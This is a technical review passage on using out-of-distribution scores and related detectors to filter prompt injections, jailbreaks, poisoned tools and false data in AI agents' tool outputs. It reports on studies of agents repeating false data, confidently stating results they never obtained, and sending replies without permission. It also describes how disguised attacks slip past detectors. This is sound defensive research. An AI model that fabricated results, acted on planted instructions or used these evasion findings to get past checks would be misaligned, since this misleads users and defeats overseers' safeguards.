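In the coin example, familiar sequences score close to 0.325, so a score of 0.105 is suspiciously low. A typicality test therefore rejects inputs whose likelihood is unusually high or low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) built such a test for batches of images in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. The test measures how far a batch's average negative log-likelihood is from the average over the training data, and rejects the batch if this distance exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, it draws many random batches from familiar data that the model did not train on and picks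 a distance that 99% of them stay below.

The test needs more than a couple of inputs. With a Glow model trained on pictures of clothing, it flagged only 14% of pairs of handwritten digits but every batch of ten. It wrongly flagged about 2% of clothing batches of either size. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 42% of pairs of house numbers and every batch of ten.

The test can also fail at any batch size. When the researchers trained Glow on celebrity faces, the likelihoods of CIFAR pictures peaked at almost the same value as those of the faces, so no threshold could reject one group and keep the other. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the test flagged only about 20% of batches of 150 CIFAR-100 pictures.

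An agent usually has to judge one reply at a time. A long web page provides many tokens to average over, but a short reply such as "540 GEL = 200.00 USD" provides perhaps ten. An attacker who controls the length of a reply could also move its average towards the normal value by adding predictable or unpredictable text.

### Distance from accepted replies

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an embedding lies from the mean embedding of accepted replies, giving more weight to deviations in directions where accepted replies vary little. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.1 among accepted replies. A reply that differs from the mean by 1 on both has a Euclidean distance of 1.4. Its Mahalanobis distance is √(0.5² + 10²), or 10.0, almost entirely because of the second number.

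The formula assumes that accepted replies form a single cluster. The travel assistant's replies would form at least three, for exchange rates, e-mails and calendar entries, and their mean could fall in the empty space between them. A reply unlike any the assistant has accepted might land there and get the lowest score. Using a separate mean for each tool would avoid this, but a new tool has no accepted replies to average.

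Nearest-neighbour distance measures how far a new reply is from the k-th closest accepted reply, so it works however many clusters the accepted replies form and whatever their shape. It depends heavily on which replies the developer has stored. A genuine cancellation notice may have no close neighbours if the assistant has never received one before. If a few malicious replies are stored by mistake, similar ones will look familiar later.

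Both distances also depend on what the embedding captures, and an encoder is likely to place a correct exchange rate and an incorrect one close together.

### Trust the Typical

In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) combined neighbourhoods and typicality in T3, a filter for prompts sent to chatbots. They fitted a model to about 40,000 safe prompts, using no harmful examples, and flagged prompts that deviated from it.

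T3 turns each prompt into three embeddings with three separate text encoders (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2). For each encoder, it then draws a ball around every safe reference prompt, just large enough to hold that prompt's k nearest neighbours among the other reference prompts. It draws a similar ball around the new prompt, but this one reaches to the k nearest neighbours among the other new prompts in the test. Four features follow:

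- Precision is 1 if the new prompt lies inside at least one reference ball, and 0 if it does not.
- Density is the number of reference balls that contain the new prompt, divided by k times the number of reference prompts.
- Recall is the share of reference prompts that lie inside the new prompt's ball.
- Coverage is 1 if the new prompt's ball contains at least one reference prompt, and 0 if it does not.

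T3 computes four features with each of three encoders, giving twelve numbers per prompt. It fits a density model to the numbers from safe prompts, using either a Gaussian mixture (a sum of bell-shaped clouds) or a one-class support vector machine (a boundary drawn around the safe data). A new prompt scores high if its numbers are unusual for a safe prompt. Ganguly and colleagues prove that, with large samples and under some conditions, expected coverage is highest when the new and reference prompts have the same distribution. Coverage therefore tests whether two distributions differ, whatever the reason.

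#### What the false positive rates measure

The paper defines FPR95 in the harmful-input sense, but its figures fit the OOD sense. The test on OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, used 1,500 safe prompts and 600 toxic ones. T3's two figures there, 22.17% and 25.17%, match 133 and 151 out of 600, and no whole number out of 1,500 gives either. In a smaller test with 250 safe prompts and 46 attacks, T3's 4.35% matches 2 out of 46. The tables therefore appear to show the share of harmful prompts that T3 accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of safe ones.

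On the reading that fits the counts, T3 accepted 22 to 25% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, and the threshold fixed the rejection of safe prompts at 5%. Ganguly and colleagues instead present the 22 to 25% as a low rate of over-refusal. T3 had also learned from 3,500 of OR-Bench's safe prompts, so the result does not show how often it would reject unusual but harmless prompts of a kind missing from its reference set.

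#### Results on prompts

The next table compares T3 with three simpler scores from the paper's appendix, on four of its benchmarks. OffensEval contains offensive social-media posts, AdvBench and HarmBench contain harmful requests, and XSTest contains harmful and harmless requests that look similar. Each cell gives the AUROC, followed by FPR95 as published.

| Score | OffensEval | AdvBench | HarmBench | XSTest |
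|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.58, 94% | 0.55, 98% | 0.58, 96% | 0.46, 98% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.80, 90% | 0.42, 100% | 0.56, 96% | 0.45, 100% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.73, 97% | 0.27, 100% | 0.41, 99% | 0.23, 100% |
| T3, Gaussian mixture | 0.99, 2.5% | 0.97, 16% | 0.76, 67% | 0.68, 81% |
| T3, support vector machine | 0.99, 2.0% | 0.96, 17% | 0.81, 59% | 0.58, 88% |

T3 separated offensive posts from safe prompts almost perfectly and did well on AdvBench. It accepted well over half of the harmful requests in HarmBench and more than 80% of those in XSTest. On the other five toxicity benchmarks, the acceptance rate ranged from 3.5% to about 21%.

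The three simpler scores did badly throughout. On the six toxicity benchmarks, AUROC was 0.51 to 0.59 for energy, 0.62 to 0.73 for Mahalanobis distance, and 0.77 to 0.84 for nearest-neighbour distance. On the six benchmarks of harmful requests and jailbreaks, all three had an FPR95 of at least 95%. The energy score used a classifier's logits, not a language model's logits over its vocabulary, so these results cover only one way to compute energy for text.

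Several AUROCs are far below 0.5, which means that harmful requests tended to score as more familiar than safe ones. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.22 on one set of malicious instructions. This is probably because the safe prompts vary widely in subject and style, while short, plainly worded harmful requests lie nearer the centre of their distribution. Likelihood has a similar problem, since it scores regular inputs as familiar whatever their source.

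The same paper shows how much such results depend on the data. In a demonstration with 10,000 safe texts from one instruction set and 2,000 toxic texts, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.944, compared with 0.733 for ordinary distance. In the main tests, which used a broader mix of safe prompts, the AUROC for Mahalanobis distance never exceeded 0.73.

#### Where T3 is fragile

Recall and coverage contribute much of T3's accuracy, and both depend on other new prompts. When Ganguly and colleagues removed the two features, FPR95 rose from at most 1.6% to between 21% and 35% on four benchmarks. One of these, Civil Comments, has an FPR95 of 17 to 21% in the main results, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. An agent that has received only one reply from a new converter has no batch of replies from that source. It could use recent replies from its other tools, but the score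 would then depend on which other replies had arrived recently.

The choice of encoder also affects performance more than the paper's text suggests. The support vector machine version's FPR95 on OffensEval rose from 2.0% to 41% with a 4-billion-parameter embedding model and to 40% with an 8-billion-parameter one. T3 still beat the simpler scores in these tests, but a developer could not expect the same performance after changing encoders.

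T3 and every other method did no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.5, on HH-RLHF, a collection of paired chatbot responses in which human raters preferred one of the two. Ganguly and colleagues treated the preferred responses as safe and the others as harmful. But the responses in a pair may differ by only a word, their embeddings typically had a cosine similarity above 0.95, and many of the preferred ones contained profanity. The paper's appendix also lists HH-RLHF among the four sources of T3's safe reference prompts for the main tests, while the main text names only the other three. If any HH-RLHF material was included, the reference set was less clean than described.

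T3 performed much better against HILL, a jailbreak method that rewrites harmful requests as innocent questions from a student. It reached an AUROC of 0.98, though on only 46 attack prompts. T3 can therefore detect attacks that are close in meaning to safe text, provided that their wording still differs.

In most of the tests, safe and harmful prompts came from different collections, so they differed in style and subject as well as in harm. T3's AUROC was about 0.98 for harmful prompts in each of fourteen languages, and Ganguly and colleagues conclude that harm shows up as the same geometric pattern in all of them. But they describe the reference prompts as English, so a Japanese prompt would be unusual among them whether or not it was harmful.

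### From prompts to tool outputs

All of T3's published tests used prompts and other chat text, not the outputs of agents' tools. The filter would probably need little data and time for tool outputs too. In the tests, about 1,000 safe examples brought its AUROC to roughly 0.9, and checking a batch of up to 64 texts took between 60 and 156 milliseconds on a high-end graphics processor, which is fast enough for an agent to run it on every reply.

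The accuracy is less likely to carry over to tool outputs, because many are structured data, such as a table of flights or a record with named fields. Text encoders learn mainly from sentences, and in a structured record the field names and punctuation may affect the embedding more than the values do. The embeddings of outputs from two honest converters that name their fields differently could then be further apart than those from an honest and a dishonest converter that use the same names.

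Many outputs are also very short. A bare "200.00" gives an encoder almost no information, and changing a few characters can completely change its meaning. Each tool an agent connects to adds new formats, so the accepted replies form many small clusters with wide gaps between them. No set of past replies covers the format of a tool published last week, whereas a reference set of 40,000 prompts can cover much of ordinary chat.

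Scoring a short text together with its context can improve detection. *PROOD* (Tint, 2025) analyses each chatbot prompt jointly with the model's response, which raised the F1 score (a measure that combines missed detections and false positives) from 0.871 to as much as 0.934. An agent's filter could similarly score the converter's reply together with the request that led to it, so that a reply about dollars would stand out after a question about the weather. Including the model's response in the score would require the model to read the converter's reply before the filter has checked it.

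### Comparing a text with its clean version

Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection measures how far a text has moved from a version without an injection. Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection*, define the drift between a text x and its clean counterpart x′ as one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings:

Drift(x, x′) = 1 − f(x)·f(x′) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖f(x′)‖)

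Here f is the encoder. The drift between two texts is 0 when their embeddings point in the same direction and 1 when the embeddings are perpendicular.

The researchers started from e-mails that participants in a public challenge had written to attack an e-mail assistant. They had GPT-3.5 write a clean version of each e-mail that kept the original task and left out the attack. This gave about 86,000 pairs of one injected and one clean text, and they added as many pairs of two clean texts. They trained four encoders on a sample of labelled pairs, so "zero-shot" describes the method only after this training. A two-component Gaussian mixture then divided the drift scores into low and high groups.

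On 51,603 test pairs, half of which contained an injection, the method's accuracy ranged from 90.8% to 95.6% depending on the encoder. It caught 82% to 95% of injections and flagged 1.7% to 5.5% of clean pairs. The abstract's false positive rate of under 3% is an average over the four encoders. The accuracy and recall figures imply slightly different false positive rates, from 0.3% to 4.1%, so the exact rates are uncertain.

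The formula requires x′, a clean counterpart of the reply, which an unconfigured source does not supply. In the experiment, GPT-3.5 made the counterpart from the attack itself. An agent could do the same with each reply, but a language model would then have to read the hostile text and remove the instructions correctly. If it could do that reliably, the agent could use the cleaned reply directly, and the drift score would add little.

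The published examples suggest that the cleaning was unreliable. In four of the five sample pairs, the clean version still contains an instruction to send the e-mail that the attacker wanted, such as "Please send an email to contact@contact.com". The rewriting mostly removed strange symbols and false system markers, so the encoders may have learned to detect those more than the instruction. The threshold is also set to flag about half of all inputs, which suited a test in which half were attacks, but attacks should be far rarer among an agent's ordinary tool outputs.

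### Changes between a model's layers

A language model processes text in a few dozen successive layers, each updating a long list of numbers called the hidden state. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, reasoned that these updates follow a regular pattern on ordinary inputs, and that an instruction that diverts the model to another task disrupts that pattern. Their method needs direct access to the hidden states, which providers of closed models do not normally give.

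The method looks at the last token of the input, before the model has written anything. If h_ℓ is the hidden state at layer ℓ, the change to the next layer is δ_ℓ = h_{ℓ+1} − h_ℓ. From a set of clean examples, normally 200, the developer computes the mean μ_ℓ and standard deviation σ_ℓ of every number in δ_ℓ. Each layer then gets the score

s_ℓ = ‖(δ_ℓ − μ_ℓ) / σ_ℓ‖

The method first scores each layer with a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between the layer's numbers. It then puts the layer scores on a common scale and computes a second Mahalanobis distance over them, this time including correlations, so that modest disturbances in several layers can add up. The threshold is the value that 90% of the clean examples stay below.

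To test this on prompt injection, Min and colleagues gave the model 100 e-mail tasks and 100 programming questions, each in three forms: clean, with an added text instruction, and with an added piece of malicious code. The rest of the content is the same in all three forms, so a difference in score cannot come from the subject or the source. For each group of tasks, they calibrated on 80 clean examples and tested on the remaining 20, rotating until they had tested all 100.

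| Model | Text instruction, both kinds of task | Code in e-mail | Code in programming questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 100% | 100% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The figures are the shares of injections the method caught. It also flagged 13% to 19% of the clean inputs, more than the intended 10%. In one e-mail about a payment of $600, an added instruction to answer in cipher raised Llama's score from 3.52 to 19.02, against a threshold of 5.15. In a programming question, adding malicious code lowered the score from 4.24 to 3.65, and the method missed it. Code is out of place in an e-mail but not in a question about code, so the smaller models' results depended on how well the attack blended in. Longer insertions tended to raise the score by less, so length does not explain the high scores.

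This comparison isolates the instruction, so it is better evidence about planted instructions than T3's benchmarks. However, the attacks were easy to detect. Some of the inserted text began with a label marking it as an instruction to the assistant, and nobody had adapted the wording to evade the method. The four models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026.

Calibration is the main obstacle for an unconfigured source. Min and colleagues found that clean examples from a general instruction set did not work for e-mail or programming questions, so the examples have to match the material the model will read. A developer can collect matching examples for the configured converter but has none yet for the second converter, whose harmless replies might disturb the layers simply because their format is new.

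The method also gives little help with false data. In a separate test on questions that invite common misconceptions, its AUROC for distinguishing a model's wrong answers from its right ones was between 0.48 and 0.58. That test covered the model's own errors, not errors in what it read, but a false exchange rate also contains no competing instruction, so there is little reason to expect it to raise the score.

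## Why an unfamiliar input is not the same as an untrustworthy one

Energy, perplexity, distance and typicality all measure how unusual a text is. An agent needs to know something else, which is whether using the text would mislead or harm its user. To justify rejecting tool outputs by their OOD score, a developer has to connect the two, and the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Harmful outputs differ statistically from outputs the agent has already accepted.
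2. The score captures that difference.
3. Harmless outputs rarely differ as much.
4. The agent should therefore reject outputs with high scores.

The three premises are empirical, so they may hold for some agents and not others. The conclusion also assumes that the agent should reject a suspicious output, when it could instead ask the user or look for a second source.

### Which replies a score can sort

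Suppose the travel assistant asks its configured converter for the value of 100 euros, and the right answer is 115 dollars. It asks the second converter about the guesthouse's 540 lari, and the right answer is 200 dollars. A score fitted on the configured converter's past replies would probably treat four possible replies as follows:

| Reply | Score | Result of a threshold | Right choice |
|---|---|---|---|
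| Familiar and correct: "100 EUR = 115.00 USD" | low | accept | accept |
| Familiar and false: "100 EUR = 151.00 USD" | low | accept | reject |
| New and correct: a record with unfamiliar field names and the value 200.00 | high | reject | accept |
| New and malicious: the same record plus an instruction to forward the user's bookings | high | reject | reject |

The threshold correctly accepts the familiar, correct reply and rejects the new, malicious one. But a threshold low enough to reject the false euro rate would also reject ordinary replies, because the false rate differs from the correct one only in the order of two digits.

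A higher threshold is more likely to separate the two new replies, because the planted instruction may add enough unfamiliarity to put their scores on opposite sides of it. But the developer cannot know in advance how much unfamiliarity an honest converter's format will add, and a long, harmless record might score above a short, malicious one.

A detector that perfectly identifies unfamiliar inputs can still be poor at identifying untrustworthy ones. For example, 1,000 replies might include 900 that are familiar and correct, 20 that are familiar and false, 70 that are new and correct, and 10 that are new and malicious. The detector would reject all 80 new replies, including the 70 correct ones, and accept the 20 familiar false ones. Its AUROC would be 1 for telling new replies from familiar ones, but only 0.63 for telling false or malicious replies from correct ones.

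### Whether harmful outputs have to look unusual

The best argument that harmful outputs look different is that a language model mostly behaves well on ordinary text, so text that an attacker uses to make it misbehave should be unusual in some way. Ganguly and colleagues built their T3 filter on this idea, writing that adversarial prompts "must deviate" from typical language to exploit a model's weaknesses.

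Some evidence indicates that disguising an attack can make it less effective. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) notes that when a program optimises an attack on a chatbot purely for success, the resulting prompt has high perplexity and is easy to detect. *PIShield* (2025) reports that a detector that reads a model's internal state still worked against attacks optimised both to succeed and to avoid detection, which suggests that the two goals may conflict. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), rewriting planted instructions as innocuous prose got almost all of them past two detectors but lowered their success rate from 38.5% to between 15.4% and 19.8%, so roughly one in six still worked.

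A more careful version of the argument is that the trace is inside the model, because a model that follows a planted instruction has to use the text containing it while writing its response. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested five ways of detecting this use on two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. They compared 2,000 attacks per model with 1,000 harmless inputs, and separated the attacks that changed the model's behaviour from those that did not.

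| Method | Model | AUROC, successful attacks | AUROC, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | Qwen | 0.949 | 0.691 |
| Attention Tracker | Gemma | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| PIShield, adapted | Qwen | 0.637 | 0.898 |
| PIShield, adapted | Gemma | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention Tracker measures how far the model's attention moves away from the user's instruction, and it was best at detecting attacks that worked. The adapted PIShield was better at detecting attacks that failed, so a detector's overall accuracy can come largely from detecting attacks that would have done no harm.

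Attention Tracker's results are good evidence that successful injected instructions leave a trace in the model, but they do not justify scoring the text alone. The trace appears only after a model has read the tool output, and it depends on the model and the user's request as well as the output. Attention Tracker also does not measure unfamiliarity, since its developers used synthetic attacks to choose which parts of the model to monitor.

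#### False data

All of this concerns attacks that exploit a weakness in the model. A false exchange rate can mislead an agent without any such weakness, because the model uses the number exactly as it should use a correct one.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested how often 14 models pass on false data. They altered only the relevant content in web search results, calculation results and summaries from a second AI agent. When the errors were plausible, the models repeated them in their answers 68.0% of the time for searches, 40.1% for summaries and 35.5% for calculations. On search questions that the models could answer correctly without a tool, the false result still displaced the right answer 56.4% of the time.

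The search test also varied the kind of error. Models adopted a false answer 68.0% of the time if it had once been true or was easy to confuse with the right one, 36.9% of the time if it was an invented name or implausible number, and 12.6% of the time if it belonged to an unrelated question. The errors that fitted in best were therefore the most damaging, and they are also the least likely to be detected by scoring how unusual the text is. Yang and colleagues did not compute OOD scores, but they had a language model rewrite each search result so that the false value fitted the surrounding text.

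Stronger models did better, but not well enough to be a reliable second line of defence. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each adopted roughly half of the plausible false answers on a smaller set of questions. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports a related problem with malfunctioning tools. In between 6% and 26% of the affected runs, the agent ended by confidently stating a result it had never obtained. This happened when the agent accepted the faulty data at first contact without noticing anything wrong.

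### How the same words can be legitimate or not

An instruction can be harmful without looking unusual. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an e-mail that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The agent should act on the request only if the approval is real. Refusing every such request would stop the attack but also block genuine refunds.

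Their argument draws on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which holds that whether it is appropriate to share information depends on the norms of the setting. The theory describes a setting in five parts: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it may be shared. For example, a laboratory can properly send a patient's test results to a doctor, but sending them to an employer would usually violate the norms. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the theory from sharing information to taking actions. They argue that a prompt injection typically falsifies one of these five parts, for example by giving a false sender or claiming a permission that nobody gave.

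One test used 4,200 pairs of e-mails written for an e-mail assistant, with the two e-mails in each pair identical except for one clause. In one pair, a contracts department asks for a document to be signed off. One version adds that company policy has already authorised the assistant to send acknowledgements, and the other says only that an automated reply is fine. Two widely used injection detectors, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, had AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart.

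That result is limited because the detectors were trained to catch cruder attacks. The clause that claims authority is visible in the text, so a classifier trained to find such claims might do much better, but it would flag true claims as well as false ones.

In a second part of the experiment, the assistant received the same e-mails under two different user requests. Sending a reply was wrong when the user asked only for a summary and right when the user asked for a reply. Any score computed from the e-mail alone must be the same in both cases. The models handled the distinction badly. Llama-3.3-70B sent a reply in more than 97% of cases when it had permission and in about half of cases when it did not. SecAlign-70B, a version of the same model with extra training against prompt injection, sent a reply without permission 85% to 88% of the time.

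The argument has a short formal version. Suppose an e-mail from the guesthouse tells the assistant that the user agreed by telephone to pay a deposit. In one possible world the user did agree, and in another the sender invented the call. If everything the assistant can observe is the same in both, it must pay with the same probability p in both. Then

P(pays in the attack) + P(refuses the genuine request) = p + (1 − p) = 1.

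At least one of the two error rates must therefore be 50% or more. Changing the threshold can only lower one rate by raising the other.

The theorem applies only if such a pair of worlds exists, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian do not prove that one exists for every agent. They also point out that verification can remove the ambiguity. If the assistant can ask the user about the telephone call, the two worlds no longer look the same. But the theorem assumes the agent can use everything it observes, including its history and the results of any checks. An OOD score uses much less information, so it will fail to distinguish many more pairs.

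### What the score would have to estimate

The premise that the score captures the relevant difference runs into trouble even for outputs that do look unusual. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an output x is harmful are

P(harmful | x) / P(harmless | x) = [p(x | harmful) / p(x | harmless)] × [P(harmful) / P(harmless)].

A density fitted on accepted outputs estimates, at best, how likely an output x is among accepted outputs. This estimate can approximate p(x | harmless) only if the accepted outputs represent all harmless ones, including those from tools the agent has never used. The estimate provides no information about p(x | harmful).

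In their critique of OOD detection, Li and colleagues argue that common scores do not even estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, because that probability also depends on what the other distribution is like. In their simplest example, each input is a single number. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that uses the exact familiar curve rates −3 as more suspicious than 2, because −3 is further from 0. Yet −3 is about 3,000 times more likely under the familiar curve than under the unfamiliar one.

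This detector has an AUROC of 0.86. If the developer replaces the correct curve with one centred far to the left, the detector gives larger numbers higher suspicion scores, and its AUROC rises to 0.92. A worse description of the familiar data can therefore make a better detector. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in image features, where making a model of familiar images progressively cruder improved its ability to detect unfamiliar ones.

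Distance-based scores have a related problem. Li and colleagues trained a network only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether Mahalanobis distance could flag dogs as out-of-distribution. Its AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance, because the network had not needed to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat.

They also measured how much of this error a better formula could remove. They trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector would not have the unfamiliar ones to train on. Even this classifier could not fully separate the harder sets, so no score computed from those features could either. Restricting Mahalanobis distance to the most useful features raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best features for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so a developer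 cannot choose them in advance without knowing which unfamiliar images the detector will see.

These experiments used images, so the figures do not carry over to tool outputs, but choosing features is probably difficult there too. A score for detecting planted instructions would need different features from one for detecting corrupted data. Recognizing the false euro rate depends on knowing the current market rate, which is not in the reply.

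### Harmless outputs from new tools

The argument also requires that harmless outputs rarely look unusual. Research on OOD detection distinguishes semantic shifts, where the input belongs to a new category, from covariate shifts, which change an input's appearance without changing the right answer. Switching from handwritten to typed digits is a covariate shift, as is switching from one trustworthy converter's layout to another's. Li and colleagues argue that in many applications people would rather have a model handle such changes than flag them. They also found that training an image classifier on example outliers can reduce its accuracy on altered but recognisable images by more than 10%.

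The most relevant test for agents concerns tools that work normally during trials and turn harmful on the final call. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) call this cognitive poisoning in *Trust No Tool*. For example, a payment service might handle several trial requests correctly and cause harm only when the agent pays a guesthouse deposit. The harm occurs only if the final call has a particular combination of settings and lacks certain safeguards, so no single message has to look suspicious.

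#### TRUST-BENCH and VISTA-Guard

Yan and colleagues built TRUST-BENCH to study such tools, using tasks from five earlier benchmarks. For each harmful case, they made a matched safe control with the same task and interface and nearly the same wording, but with the missing safeguard restored. Two people audited the pairs, and the researchers repaired or removed those that failed. The benchmark has 1,970 episodes, each containing three exploratory calls, a proposed final call and the correct decision (execute or reject). A guard cannot succeed just by recognising a type of tool or task, because of the matched controls.

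The researchers' guard, VISTA-Guard, summarises the exploratory calls in a short record that includes, for example, how often the tool issued a warning or returned a different object from the one expected. It adds the settings of the proposed final call and passes everything to a fine-tuned language model, which assigns log-probabilities to the labels "low risk" and "high risk". A softmax over the two gives the probability of high risk, and the guard rejects the call if that probability reaches a threshold set on the training data. Unlike an OOD score, VISTA-Guard learns from labelled examples of harmful and normal calls, so it should be better at telling harm from novelty.

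A guard can avoid every harmful call by rejecting everything, and it can avoid every wrongful rejection by accepting everything. To penalise both, Yan and colleagues define a measure called GuardedJoint:

GuardedJoint = max(0, 100 − 2 × AMR − 1.5 × RNR).

AMR is the percentage of malicious calls that the guard accepts, and RNR is the percentage of normal calls that it rejects. A guard that accepts every call or rejects every call scores zero. The weights are based on an assumption about how harmful each type of error is, but the ranking of the main methods stayed the same when the researchers varied the penalty for accepting malicious calls.

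| Guard | Test | AMR | RNR | GuardedJoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA-Guard | TRUST-BENCH | 4.2% | 5.0% | 84.2 |
| VISTA-Guard | unseen tools | 2.4% | 25.5% | 56.9 |
| ToolShield | TRUST-BENCH | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| ToolShield | unseen tools | 8.3% | 26.7% | 43.3 |
| GPT-5.4 as judge, no training | TRUST-BENCH | 22.2% | 80.4% | 0 |
| Model given only the final call | TRUST-BENCH | 4.5% | 89.0% | 0 |

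The row for unseen tools comes from 9,216 episodes in two other benchmarks, which also include harmful and normal calls. VISTA-Guard's score fell by 27 points there, entirely because it was five times as likely to reject a normal call. It accepted slightly fewer malicious calls than before. Although the guard was trained to recognise harm, it treated many unfamiliar but harmless calls as dangerous.

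This problem would not have shown up in another of the paper's tests. On 1,040 harmful episodes from 17 unseen families of tools, a variant of VISTA-Guard caught 99.5% with a threshold that flagged only 5% of normal calls on TRUST-BENCH. But because every harmful episode was also unfamiliar, a detector that rejected any unknown tool would have done just as well.

The two main tests are not perfectly comparable. The score of 84.2 belongs to the best of six language models used inside VISTA-Guard, and the other five averaged between 39.0 and 67.6. The attacks on unseen tools also seem to have been more obvious. ToolShield, which looks for dangerous patterns in individual calls, missed every malicious call on TRUST-BENCH but only 8.3% of those on unseen tools. Part of the change in VISTA-Guard's results may come from this difference in attacks.

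The attacks in TRUST-BENCH may also be easier to detect than real ones. In one published example, the harmful tool had failed two consistency checks before the final call. A harmful tool that passed every check would leave VISTA-Guard with much less evidence.

A guard can tell little from one message, as the last row of the table shows. A fine-tuned model rejected 89% of normal calls when given only the final call, but 18.8% when also given the record of the exploratory calls. An OOD score applied to the tool's exploratory replies would leave out the final call, which is the one that does the damage.

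### What defenders of OOD scores can answer

The score may still be useful where harmless novelty is rare. If only 2 of the 1,000 imagined replies were new and correct, instead of 70, a perfect detector of new replies would reject 12, of which 10 would be malicious. Harmless novelty might be this rare for a bank's assistant with three fixed tools, because those tools are unlikely to start producing unfamiliar text. But the travel assistant searches the registry only when its configured tools cannot answer, so every useful reply it finds there will be new.

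Defenders can also say that no single filter has to catch everything, and that other checks should handle false data. This is reasonable as long as nobody treats a low score as evidence that a reply is true.

Another answer is to score more than the text of one reply. In a further experiment, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave three models a request that went beyond what the user had delegated. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried it out in 29.9% of cases, but in only 7.0% after it had seen earlier, legitimate requests from the same sender. The rate fell less for Gemini 3 Pro, from 32.2% to 24.2%, and for GPT-5.4, from 36.2% to 24.5%. These results suggest that a departure from an established pattern can be informative. But every departure in this test was unauthorised by design, so the test did not measure how often the models would have refused a legitimate new request.

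*DriftNet* (2026) applies a similar idea to the agent's own behaviour, using the record of its actions to detect when a planted instruction has diverted it. Such a detector would ignore a strange but harmless reply that didn't affect the agent's actions. However, it can't detect an attack until the agent's behaviour changes.

The most promising answer is to stop rejecting inputs solely because they score high. Shi and colleagues already let the user decide when a score falls in a middle range. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a defence that lets outside content justify an action if the agent can trace valid support for it. In one example, the defence blocked a transfer because nothing supported the claim that a service charge was due. In another, it allowed an update that depended on outside content because the evidence for it was valid.

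For the second converter, the assistant could compare the rate with another source when the score is high. The correct reply of 200 dollars would pass after a short delay. The false euro rate would score too low to trigger the comparison, so the assistant would also need to check some familiar-looking replies, perhaps whenever a payment depends on them.

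## What can be detected when the scores overlap

The false reply "100 EUR = 151.00 USD" would pass an OOD filter because its score falls among those of correct replies. A better scoring method might catch such a reply, depending on why the scores overlap.

### Score overlap and input overlap

Score overlap occurs when a filter gives different replies the same score. For example, a filter that scores replies only by their length can't distinguish "540 GEL = 200.00 USD" from "Forward all bookings", because both have 20 characters. A better score can fix this, since one based on the words could easily tell the two replies apart.

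Input overlap is harder to handle. Suppose 540 lari is worth 200 dollars today and 210 next month. If a dishonest converter answers "540 GEL = 200.00 USD" next month, its false reply will match today's correct one character for character. Any score computed from the text alone will be the same for both replies.

Developers can test whether overlapping scores reflect overlapping inputs by training a classifier on labelled examples from both groups. If the classifier separates new examples well, the original score was discarding useful information. If it fails, the inputs may overlap, or the classifier may be too weak or trained on too few examples. Any of these could explain T3's near-chance result on HH-RLHF.

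Li and colleagues tested such a classifier on a difficult set of unfamiliar images. Even with image features from the largest network they tried, which was trained on internet-scale data, its AUROC was more than 5 percentage points below perfect. They call this error irreducible, but it is irreducible only for scores that use the same features. Another network might extract features that separate the images.

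They also added a distance score to softmax confidence. The sum did better than either score alone for some networks on images of textures, but it had no clear advantage on two other datasets. Combining scores can help when each discards information that the other keeps, but it can't recover information already missing from the features both scores use.

### What a high AUROC can hide

A simple model shows how much error remains at different amounts of overlap. Suppose the OOD scores of familiar replies follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of unfamiliar replies follow a curve of the same width with mean d. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The difference between a random unfamiliar score and a random familiar one has mean d and standard deviation √2, so

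AUROC = Φ(d/√2).

To catch 95% of unfamiliar replies, the threshold must be 1.645 below their mean, at d − 1.645. The false-alarm rate is the share of familiar replies above that threshold:

false alarms = Φ(1.645 − d).

To catch 99%, the developer replaces 1.645 with 2.326.

| Distance d | AUROC | False alarms when catching 95% | False alarms when catching 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 74% | 91% |
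| 2 | 0.92 | 36% | 63% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 9% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 1% | 5% |

FPR95 has the same value under both definitions here because the two curves have the same width. If the widths were different, the two values would usually differ.

An agent whose detector has an AUROC of 0.92 would reject more than a third of familiar replies, although that score may look good in a comparison of methods. Even 0.98 can be too low for an agent that makes many calls. If a task needs 20 familiar replies and false alarms are independent, 84% of tasks would have at least one false alarm at d = 3 (AUROC 0.98), and 17% would at d = 4.

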